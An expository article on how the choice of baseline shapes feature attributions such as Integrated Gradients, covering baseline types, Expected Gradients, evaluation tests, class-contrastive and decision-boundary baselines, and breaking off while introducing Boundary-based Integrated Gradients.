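# Baselines in Feature Attribution, and Methods That Start from the Decision Boundary Instead

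## What a feature attribution is and why it needs a baseline

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The features can be pixels, words, or the entries on a loan application. For images, the scores are usually drawn as a heatmap over the picture. Developers use attributions to find out what a model has learned. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) examined a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, and found that it had learned to use the name "charles" as evidence of a yes/no question.

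Many of these methods compare the input with a second input, the baseline, and divide the difference between the model's two outputs among the features. The user normally chooses the baseline (for images, often an all-black picture), and a different choice changes the scores. A newer group of methods uses the model's gradients to find the comparison point, at or just past the boundary where the predicted class changes.

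There are no known correct scores to check an attribution against. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that scoring an input's $d$ features means finding $d$ unknowns from a single known prediction, and that this problem has infinitely many solutions. Researchers therefore specify properties that the scores should have and look for methods that satisfy them. Wang and colleagues add that a method can satisfy all of these properties and still produce a useless explanation.

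### The gradient, and where it goes flat

Attribution seems simple in a linear model. If the output is $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, then feature $i$ contributes $w_ix_i$. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but it has a gradient. For each feature, the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves a little and the others stay fixed. Close to the input, the network behaves almost like a linear model with the gradient as its weights. The gradient is therefore a natural first attempt at an attribution, either alone or multiplied by the feature values, and computing it takes only one backward pass.

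The trouble is the phrase "close to the input". Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t).$$

This function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ a score of zero, and multiplying the gradient by the feature value still gives zero. Yet $x$ is the only feature, so it must be responsible for the output being 1 rather than 0. Researchers call this saturation. It is common in trained classifiers, because changing the pixels can barely raise a class probability that is already 0.999.

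Feature attribution needs a baseline because explaining why $x$ matters at 2 requires comparing it with some other value, such as 0. Sundararajan and colleagues liken this to how people assign blame, which is by imagining that the cause was absent and asking what would have happened. A network usually has no way to represent a missing pixel, so a baseline input has to stand in for absence. For object recognition, the researchers propose a black image.

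Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, interpret the baseline as the context of the explanation. Suppose a bank's model has refused someone a loan. An explanation that attributes the refusal to the applicant's age is of little use to the applicant. A baseline with the same age as the applicant, but different values for the features the applicant can change, assigns all of the credit and blame to those features. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful, but they concede that the user has to select the baseline and interpret its effect on the scores, and that sometimes no baseline is more compelling than another.

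### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues built on this idea, sums gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For a model $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The number $\alpha$ marks the position on the line, with 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope of $F$ in feature $i$ along the line. The factor in front is the difference between the feature's values in the input and the baseline. Multiplying this difference by the average slope gives a change in the output, which is the feature's score. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input scores zero, however steep the slope.

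For the saturated function, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the change in the output.

Practitioners usually approximate the integral for a real network by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral in most cases, though a machine-translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline, and using more points if they don't.

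Nothing in the construction requires a straight line. Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be any reasonably smooth curve that starts at the baseline and ends at the input. The general path integral is

$$A_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

For each feature $i$, a path method multiplies the slope in that feature by the speed at which the curve moves it, and integrates the product along the curve. On a straight line that speed is the constant $x_i - x'_i$, so it can be moved outside the integral, which gives the IG formula.

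The scores over all features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. By the chain rule, the slope-times-speed products at a given moment sum to the rate at which $F$ is changing along the curve, and integrating that rate from start to finish gives the total change in $F$. The total therefore depends only on the two endpoints, while the split among the features also depends on the curve between them.

This argument has a technical gap for networks built from ReLUs, because their output has creases where no gradient exists. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) closes the gap for the functions that common networks compute, provided that the path doesn't run along a crease. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no partial derivatives anywhere on the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1), so IG is undefined along that path.

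### The properties attributions should have

Four requirements come up again and again in this literature, usually under the name of axioms.

*Sensitivity* requires that if the baseline and the input differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this requirement on the saturated function.

*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks that compute the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ. A method that uses only the gradients of the overall function along a path fixed in advance satisfies this requirement automatically.

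*Completeness* means that the scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the starting point. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that this property gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of 0.3 means the feature accounts for an increase of 0.3 in the output, and a negative score means the feature lowered the output.

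*Symmetry* applies to two features that can be swapped without changing the function. If they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal scores. The straight path from the baseline to the input guarantees this, but a curved path can split the credit for $x_1x_2$ unevenly.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that completeness implies sensitivity. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, narrowed that claim to monotone paths, on which each feature moves in one direction only. On any other path, a feature can change, return to its starting value, and still receive a nonzero score. This matters for methods whose paths follow an attack algorithm, because those paths need not be monotone.

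The 2017 paper's claim that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry is false as stated. Lerma and Lucas constructed a two-dimensional counterexample, a rule that picks a curved path except when the two features equal each other at both ends of the path, which is the only case the axiom covers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recovered a uniqueness result for monotone paths by also requiring that the scores stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change, as when a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

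But these theorems don't determine which baseline to use, because every axiom takes the baseline as given, alongside the input. IG satisfies all four axioms whether the baseline is a black image, a grey one, or a photograph of a dog.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Consider a classifier with two features and a single score

$$z = 2x_1 + x_2 - 2 .$$

The score $z$ is a logit, a raw class score that has not been converted into a probability. The classifier predicts the positive class when $z$ is above zero and the negative class when it is below. The input to explain is (1,1), where $z = 1$, so the prediction is positive.

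The gradient is (2,1) everywhere, so its average along any line is also (2,1). IG therefore reduces to $2(1 - x'_1)$ for the first feature and $1 - x'_2$ for the second.

| Baseline | Logit at the baseline | Change in the logit | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is complete, meaning the two scores add up to the change in the logit, and every row also satisfies the other axioms. But with baseline (0,0) the first feature matters twice as much as the second, with (1,0) only the second matters, and with (0,1) only the first does. With the input as its own baseline, there is no change in the logit to explain.

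The baseline seems to be the only explanation for this, because the model has no saturation and no interaction between its features. The path doesn't matter either, since the gradient is constant and the general path integral therefore gives the same scores on every curve between the same two points. The seemingly obvious scores for a linear model, $w_ix_i$, are the ones in the first row of the table, so they also assume a baseline of zero.

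The choice of baseline also changes the attributions for models with interactions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through $f = x_1x_2$ at the same input. IG gives (½, ½) from the baseline (0,0) and (0, 1) from (1,0), because only $x_2$ changes along the path from (1,0). They regard both answers as valid relative to their baselines, since each is based on a different comparison. That seems right, but the user still has to decide which comparison they want. *FRInGe* (2026) warns that different baselines can yield qualitatively different explanations, and in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), a quality score for IG on ImageNet photographs ranges from 0.156 to 0.304 across three common baselines.

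### The decision boundary and adversarial examples

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. For the small classifier, it is the line $2x_1 + x_2 = 2$. The baseline (1,0) lies on that line, and (0,0) and (0,1) lie on the negative side. For more than two classes, *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) uses the standard rule that the prediction is the class with the largest score, so the boundary between two classes is where their scores tie for largest.

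An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that the model puts it in a different class. In a demonstration by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the alteration to a photograph was about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and it was enough to change the classification by the network GoogLeNet. Their recipe takes a single step:

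$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The loss $L(x,y)$, which training minimizes, is large when the model gives the true class $y$ a low probability. The gradient shows which way to move each feature to increase the loss. Taking only the sign of the gradient discards the sizes, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$.

For a linear classifier, this is the most damaging change possible when no feature may move by more than $\epsilon$. The logit shifts by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of features even when $\epsilon$ is fixed. On the small classifier, both features drop by $\epsilon$ and the logit falls by $3\epsilon$, so the class flips once $\epsilon$ exceeds ⅓. A step of 0.4 leads to (0.6, 0.6), where $z = -0.2$. That is a large change to each of two features, but a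 photograph has many thousands of pixel values, so a smaller change to each can flip the class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a step of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

In a deep network the gradient changes along the step, so one long step is only an approximation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the signed step is designed to be fast, not to produce the smallest possible change. The step can stop short of the boundary or go well past it.

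Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. With step size $\alpha$,

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for the projection, which moves the point back to the nearest allowed one if a step leaves the allowed region around the original input. When no feature may move by more than $\epsilon$, the projection clips each feature to the range from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$. On the small classifier with $\epsilon = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, the first step goes to (0.75, 0.75), where $z$ is 0.25, still positive. The second step would go to (0.5, 0.5), but clipping moves it back to (0.6, 0.6).

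These formulas describe an untargeted attack, which raises the loss on the true class to make the model predict any other class. A targeted attack aims for a specific class. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) uses a single update rule for both. The targeted version replaces $y$ with the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss on the target. The two attacks move the input in the same direction when there are only two classes, but they can produce very different adversarial examples when there are a thousand.

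Even the same attack on the same input can end at very different points. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points around each image, including 100,000 restarts for each of five images. The final losses were nearly the same, but the endpoints lay about as far apart as two random points in the allowed region, with angles close to 90° between them. An attacker can use any of these runs, but the variation is a concern for an attribution method that uses the endpoint as its starting point, because IG multiplies each slope by the distance the feature moved, and two such endpoints imply quite different distances.

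Sundararajan and colleagues warned against adversarial baselines in 2017. Their example was a picture of a microscope, altered imperceptibly until the network gave the label "elephant" a score of zero. As a baseline for explaining an elephant picture, it passes the usual check of a near-zero score, but the attributions can pick up artefacts of the doctored image. The researchers wanted a baseline that conveys "a complete absence of signal". An adversarial example made from the elephant picture itself, unlike the doctored microscope, differs very little from the input being explained. But it still contains signal, so the warning remains relevant.

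### Insertion and deletion scores

To rank attribution methods, researchers need a test that doesn't require knowing the true scores. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two such tests that have become standard. The deletion test removes pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each removal. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A small area is good, because the probability drops sharply early on if the attribution has found the pixels the model relies on. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order to an empty canvas, and a large area is good.

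Removing a pixel again requires choosing a value to replace it. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant value rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the image. They explain that on a plain canvas, the classifier might label an oval patch of inserted pixels as a balloon.

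In the small classifier, the values that replace removed features determine which attribution scores better on the deletion test. The logistic function $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns the logit $z$ into a probability, and the two attributions are (2,1), from baseline (0,0), and (0,1), from baseline (1,0). The test removes $x_1$ first for (2,1) and $x_2$ first for (0,1). If removal sets a feature to 0, the deletion scores are 0.35 for (2,1) and 0.46 for (0,1), so (2,1) is better. If removal gives each feature its value in the point (1,0), the scores are 0.67 and 0.56, so (0,1) is better. Each attribution does better than the other when the test takes its replacement values from that attribution's own baseline.

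## What changes when the baseline changes

A new baseline changed which feature mattered in the two-feature classifier, and the same thing happens with photographs. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applied IG to Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The scores left out the black parts of a killer whale and highlighted the green background in a picture of a goldfinch.

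The whale result follows from the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the IG formula. With an all-black baseline, this factor is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels score zero even if the network recognised the whale by its black skin. Any other constant-colour baseline does the same to pixels of its own colour. The factor also shrinks the scores of pixels close to the baseline colour. With a black baseline and a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a dark pixel at 0.1 needs an average slope nine times as steep as a bright pixel at 0.9 to get the same score.

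Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the inventors of IG knew that a feature equal to its baseline value scores zero, and that this is part of what a baseline means. If black stands for "nothing here", a black pixel should score zero. This becomes a problem when the value that stands for absence also carries information. Their example is a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal, IG with an all-zero baseline gives blood sugar no importance.

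The baseline also determines which images the slopes are measured on. On Inception V4, the output for the correct class rose quickly near the black end of the line and then flattened, so most of each score came from images that were still nearly black. A different baseline replaces those images with others, and the network may behave differently on them.

Zero is still a common default. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that checks attribution methods on models with known answers, uses a baseline of zero unless a test's description specifies another, because zero is "typically considered a neutral choice".

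### What each baseline counts as missing

Every baseline contains an assumption about what a feature looks like when it is absent. These are the main kinds for images:

| Baseline | How to make it | What a "missing" pixel is |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Give every pixel the same colour | A pixel of that colour |
| Maximum distance | Move each pixel to the far end of its range | A pixel as different as possible from the original |
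| Blurred | Mix each pixel with its neighbours | A pixel without its fine detail |
| Uniform noise | Draw each pixel at random from the full range | A pixel that could have any value |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to each pixel | A pixel with a value somewhere near the original |
| Training examples | Use other images from the training data | The same pixel in some other picture |

The maximum-distance baseline addresses the whale problem by setting each pixel to whichever end of its range is farther away. A pixel at 0.3 goes to 1 and a pixel at 0.8 goes to 0. Every pixel therefore changes by at least half its range, and none can score zero merely because its colour matches the baseline. But the resulting image is close to a photographic negative. Sturmfels and colleagues object that it contains a lot of information about the original picture, so it can hardly represent a lack of information.

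A blurred baseline fits human intuition better, since a blurred picture looks like a picture with something missing. It is biased towards edges and texture, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when blurred. The whale may still get little attribution, because the middle of a large black patch stays black after blurring.

Noise is not tied to one colour, but any single noise image will match the input at some pixels by chance, and those pixels get low scores regardless of their importance. Both noise baselines also treat pixels as independent, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values.

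Some baselines remove only one chosen concept. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, apply IG to a network's internal activations instead of the input pixels. They find the direction in those activations that corresponds to a human concept such as "striped", then create a "concept-forgetting" baseline by moving the original activation some distance backwards along that direction. They compared it with uninformative baselines such as a black image, and expect the best choice to depend on the application.

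### Averaging over many baselines

If one random baseline leaves accidental gaps, an obvious remedy is to use many and average the scores. Expected Gradients, which Erion and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, does this with a whole distribution $D$ of baselines:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

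The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over random draws of a baseline $x'$ from $D$ and a position $\alpha$ on the line from that baseline to the input. For each draw, the method computes the gradient at that point and multiplies it by the feature's change from baseline to input. In the usual version, $D$ is the training set, so the scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the training examples.

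Sturmfels and colleagues altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the digit, from black for a 0 to white for a 9. A network trained on these images reached over 99% accuracy, and removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected Gradients highlighted the corner, while a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, highlighted the digit and produced a result that looked more sensible to a human eye. A black baseline would be a poor choice here because the corner of every 0 is also black and would score zero. Expected Gradients uses training images as baselines, and some of those have brighter corners, so it can give the black corner a nonzero score.

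Expected Gradients needs more computation than IG. When Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 gradient evaluations for each method, Expected Gradients came less close to completeness, because the evaluations have to cover both the positions on the line and the choice of baseline. They leave it to the user to decide whether avoiding blindness to one colour is worth this. Computing a full path for each of many baselines multiplies the computation IG needs by the number of baselines. The user also needs access to the training data, or at least a sample of it.

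Expected Gradients still requires somebody to choose $D$, so Erion and colleagues seem to go too far when they present it as eliminating the choice of baseline that IG requires. Sturmfels and colleagues ask, "Have we simply postponed the problem?" They favour the training data because supervised learning already assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. That is a reason to use the training data as $D$, but the scores still depend on that choice.

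The dependence is easy to compute for a linear model. The slope $w_i$ is the same everywhere, so the average reduces to

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i),$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's mean over $D$. This is just IG with the mean as its baseline. On the small classifier $z = 2x_1 + x_2 - 2$ with input (1,1), reference data with a mean of (0.5, 0.5) gives scores of 1 and 0.5. Reference data with a mean of (0.9, 0.2) gives 0.2 and 0.8, so the ranking flips although the model and the input are the same. The blind spot has also moved. In a linear model, a feature now scores zero when its value is average.

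Deep networks aren't linear, so averaging over baselines generally gives a different result from a single run with the mean image. But Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020), in *GANMEX*, suspect that something similar happens with photographs. Objects appear in different places across training images, so the average image often resembles a uniform picture.

### Which baseline does best

To compare the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels in 1,000 correctly classified images with either a mean value or a blurred version, and measured how fast the logit of the true class fell. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise beat most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels by blurring, which suggests that the test's replacement method is itself a choice of baseline.

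In a second test, the researchers removed a box around the centre of mass of the scores, because a single missing pixel is easy to guess from its neighbours. All the baselines then did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores. The researchers suggest this is because the object is usually in the middle of the picture anyway. They conclude that there is no best baseline. They doubt that such tests can settle the matter, since a network has never seen pictures with pixels removed and may fail on them for that reason alone.

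Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar comparison on tables of data:

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity, from motion sensors | 10,299 | 561 | 6 |
| Credit card fraud | 50,000 | 30 | 2 |
| Crime in US communities | 1,993 | 100 | 2 |
| Spam email | 4,601 | 57 | 2 |
| COMPAS, on reoffending | 7,214 | 11 | 2 |

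The researchers tested IG and three other attribution methods that take a baseline. DeepLIFT passes differences from the baseline back through the network layer by layer. KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP estimate Shapley values, a game-theory measure of each feature's average effect when it is added to the others. The researchers used KernelSHAP to explain a support vector machine and the other methods to explain a neural network with one hidden layer. They chose a shallow network because deeper ones tend to smooth over noise in the input, which would have hidden the effect they wanted to measure.

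They tried constant, maximum-distance, blurred, Gaussian and uniform baselines, along with an "expectation" baseline that averages a sample of training examples. For each combination, they ran a version of the deletion test in which they replaced the top-scoring K percent of features with random noise and measured the drop in F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

No baseline was best in every case. Averaged over the five datasets, the constant, blurred, Gaussian and expectation baselines performed similarly. The uniform and maximum-distance baselines did worse, and were often little or no better than a random one. All of them did equally well on the fraud data, but Haug and colleagues urge caution about that result because the classes are extremely unbalanced. The poor result for uniform noise is the opposite of what Sturmfels and colleagues found on images. Haug and colleagues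 suggest that a baseline works better the closer it stays to the real data, and that drawing random values independently for each column can produce a record unlike any real one.

Haug and colleagues' good result for the constant baseline is only weak evidence for using zero in general. They had first rescaled every continuous feature to a mean of zero, so on those features an all-zero baseline is the average record, nearly the same as the expectation baseline. On raw data, zero can mean something quite different. In their example, a categorical feature is coded 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 is one of the categories.

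### Choosing the baseline as choosing the question

In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) argue that the baseline is useful, even though the results so far make it look like a nuisance. In their view, each baseline corresponds to a different question, and a user may have good reasons to ask more than one.

Their network reads a map of one year's surface temperatures, with 10,512 grid cells, and estimates the global mean temperature due to outside influences such as greenhouse gases and the sun. To do this it has to ignore natural fluctuations such as El Niño. The maps come from 80 runs of a climate model. For the 2022 map from one of these runs the network's answer was 15.4°C, and the researchers explained that one answer against four baselines:

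| Baseline map | Output at the baseline | Difference to explain | Where the scores were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

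The first row explains why the planet isn't at freezing point, and the heat of the tropics is a sensible explanation. The second row explains why 2022 was warmer than the late nineteenth century. The Himalayas matter a great deal in the second explanation but not much in the first. Someone who took the zero-baseline map for an explanation of global warming would draw the wrong conclusion.

The 2025 baseline map had a strong El Niño-type pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, and the 2022 map did not. The scores gave this large difference almost no weight, which suggests that the network had learned to treat it as natural fluctuation. IG and DeepSHAP produced almost identical attribution maps whenever they used the same baseline, so the baseline mattered far more than the method in this experiment. The researchers note, however, that the network was simple and the task close to linear.

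Sarpong and Commey, in their July 2026 survey, turn this defence into a rule. They consider baseline dependence a failure only if researchers don't say which baseline they used, or if they present the result as the one true attribution. Otherwise the scores are supposed to change. Their ten-item reporting checklist asks for:

- the model and the exact output being explained;
- what counts as a feature, and how the scores were processed for display;
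- the baseline, or the distribution of baselines and the number of samples;
- how the method represents an absent feature;
- the path or sampling scheme;
- the axioms that the method satisfies and those it doesn't;
- the computing budget, random seeds and uncertainty;
- a check that the scores change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised;
- at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
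- known failure modes for the setting.

Reporting the baseline would prevent a good deal of confusion. If two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey want researchers to check that both used the same output and the same baseline before calling it a real disagreement. But reporting a baseline is easier than choosing one. A climate scientist can say what 2022 should be compared with, while someone who asks why a network classified an image as a goldfinch usually has no particular comparison in mind. For images, the survey calls the zero baseline, which is black, almost always wrong and recommends a blurred or mean image instead. But it also says that the mean image of ImageNet is a uniform grey, which has the same problem with grey pixels that black has with black ones.

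Some methods have a baseline that the user never sees. For instance, multiplying the gradient by the input approximates the difference between the model's output for that input and its output for an input of zero. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that preprocessing changes this comparison. The baseline is a literal zero if the inputs are raw measurements, but it is the average state if they have been rescaled to a mean of zero.

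In this August 2026 study, the researchers tested attribution methods on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations for a chaotic flow that meteorologists use as a toy model of the weather. They trained a network to predict the state of the system a short time ahead. Because they knew the equations, they could also compute the true derivatives and insert them into the formulas of three families of methods:

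- the derivative alone, which corresponds to the plain gradient;
- the derivative times the input, which corresponds to methods with a hidden baseline;
- the derivative integrated along a path from a chosen baseline, which corresponds to IG.

Each of the two families of attribution methods agreed best with the physical reference built from its own formula. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, excluding one variant that discards negative contributions, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the other family's reference. The signs of the scores depended much less on the choice of reference, agreeing 90–100% of the time with the matching one and 65–76% with the other. A method can therefore look badly wrong simply because it is compared with a reference that measures something else.

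This is good evidence that hidden and explicit baselines lead to different explanations even when the true dynamics are known. It is less informative about how to choose a baseline for IG. Higgs and colleagues used the average state as the baseline for both the network and the physical reference, so close agreement between the two shows that the network had learned roughly the right derivatives, not that the average was the right baseline. They also note that a system with three variables is a best case.

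### Baselines from another class

Mamalakis and colleagues argue for using several baselines only in regression, where the output is a number. They think that in classification the question is already set by the classes, so a single baseline that favours no class should be enough.

Shih and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt this. Suppose a network sorts pictures into apples, oranges and bananas. Roundness helps answer "Why is this an apple?" but not "Why is this an apple and not an orange?", where colour should matter.

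The simple way to ask the second question is to explain the difference between the apple score and the orange score. Shih and colleagues argue that this fails with a black baseline. IG is linear in the output, so the result is the apple attribution minus the orange attribution. The orange score probably stays close to zero along the path from a black picture to an apple, so the orange attribution is also close to zero and the user gets the ordinary explanation of "apple".

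Their solution, GANMEX, is to start from a realistic orange that looks as much like this apple as possible. For an input $x$ and a target class $t$, the ideal baseline minimises

$$\|x - \tilde{x}\| - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log S_t(\tilde{x}).$$

The first term keeps the baseline $\tilde{x}$ close to the input. $R$ is the probability that $\tilde{x}$ is a realistic image, and $S_t$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class. Using the nearest training image of an orange as the baseline would be simpler, but in a space with so many dimensions, even the nearest training image is usually far from the input.

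GANMEX produces the baseline with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. Shih and colleagues adapted StarGAN, which converts images from one class to another. StarGAN normally trains its own classifier to check whether a converted image belongs to the target class. They replaced that classifier with the one they wanted to explain and froze it during training. They also added a penalty on the pixel-by-pixel difference between the converted image and the input.

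Both changes were necessary. Without the classifier inside the system, the attributions failed a test that scrambles the classifier's weights and checks whether the explanation changes. The generated image could drift further from the original if the penalty was removed. With both changes, the new baselines improved the heatmaps and beat existing baselines on several measures. They worked with IG, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and a method that covers parts of the image.

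The user still has to choose a target class and a generator, though these choices are easier to justify than a colour. The target class is part of the question the user is asking. The generator is harder to defend because it is a second trained network with its own flaws, and how it represents a realistic orange affects every score. Shih and colleagues included the realism term, the one with $R$, because the closest image of another class can easily be unrealistic. Without that term, the formula describes a search for a nearby image that the classifier puts in the target class, which is a targeted adversarial attack.

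### Guidelines that lead to the decision boundary

The idea of a baseline that favours no class has a problem of its own, which is that a classifier has many such points. On the small classifier, every point on the line $2x_1 + x_2 = 2$ gives both classes a probability of one half. Three of them give these scores for the input (1,1):

| Neutral baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
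| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Neutrality narrows the choice from a plane to a line, but the scores along that line still run from one extreme to the other.

*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) recommends a baseline that lies on the decision boundary and meets two more conditions: it is inside the region that the data occupy, and it is as close as possible to the input. In the table this would be (0.6, 0.8), provided there are data nearby. Staying inside the data matters because training has shaped the boundary only there. Closeness keeps the line to the input from crossing other parts of the boundary, where steep gradients unrelated to this input would enter the sum.

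Informed Baseline Search looks for points on the decision boundary between two classes. It starts at a data point, picks a random training example from the class to which the model assigns the lower probability at that point, and moves part of the way towards it. The step is proportional to how far the model's output is from one half, so the steps shrink near the boundary. If a step crosses the boundary, the next one moves back towards the other class. Repeating the search yields many boundary points, and the user takes the one nearest to the input.

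The researchers tested this only with IG and only on synthetic data. They used two datasets with two features (one of them a pair of spirals), one with three features, and a set of 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels were informative. With two features, the boundary points agreed with those from SplineCAM, a tool that computes a network's boundary exactly. For the datasets with more features, they relied on DeepView, which projects the data onto a plane and had misplaced the boundary of the spirals. So there is decent evidence that the procedure finds the boundary in simple cases.

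The evidence that the resulting attributions are better is weaker. Morasso and colleagues emphasise that the nearest boundary point gave only positive scores, while distant or random baselines gave a mixture of signs. In a linear classifier this has to happen. The nearest boundary point to $x$ lies straight down the gradient, at $x - zw/\|w\|^2$, so the score of feature $i$ is

$$\frac{w_i^2}{\|w\|^2}\,z .$$

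A square is never negative, so for an input in the positive class every score is zero or above, including the score of a feature with a negative weight. Positive scores result from where the baseline is, so they don't confirm that the attribution is accurate. They also don't show whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the model's output for the class, so Morasso and colleagues advise looking at the average gradient separately from the distance moved.

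The guidelines can also conflict. For a photograph, the nearest point on the boundary may be an adversarial example that resembles no real picture of the other class. A baseline within the data distribution would then have to be farther from the photograph, and the user would have to decide how much extra distance to accept.

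## Boundary-based Integrated Gradients: a straight line from the nearest boundary

Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) is IG with the nearest adversarial example as its baseline. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) developed it in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* while trying to explain a side effect of adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. Heatmaps for these robust networks also tend to be sharper and to fall more on the object in the picture.

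Their explanation is that in a robust network, the gradient at the input is nearly perpendicular to the closest part of the decision boundary, so an ordinary attribution already describes how the network separates the classes. BIG is meant to give ordinary networks the same benefit by starting at the boundary.

### Where the gradient misses the boundary

A linear classifier has one flat boundary, and the vector perpendicular to that boundary, called its normal vector, is given by the classifier's weights. For the small classifier $z = 2x_1 + x_2 - 2$, it is (2,1). Wang and colleagues argue that this vector is the only faithful explanation of the classifier's decisions. Other directions, such as (1,0), also raise the score, but they don't describe how the classifier divides up the inputs. The gradient equals the normal vector at every input, so the average gradient in IG equals it too. IG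 then multiplies each component of that average by the distance the corresponding feature moved.

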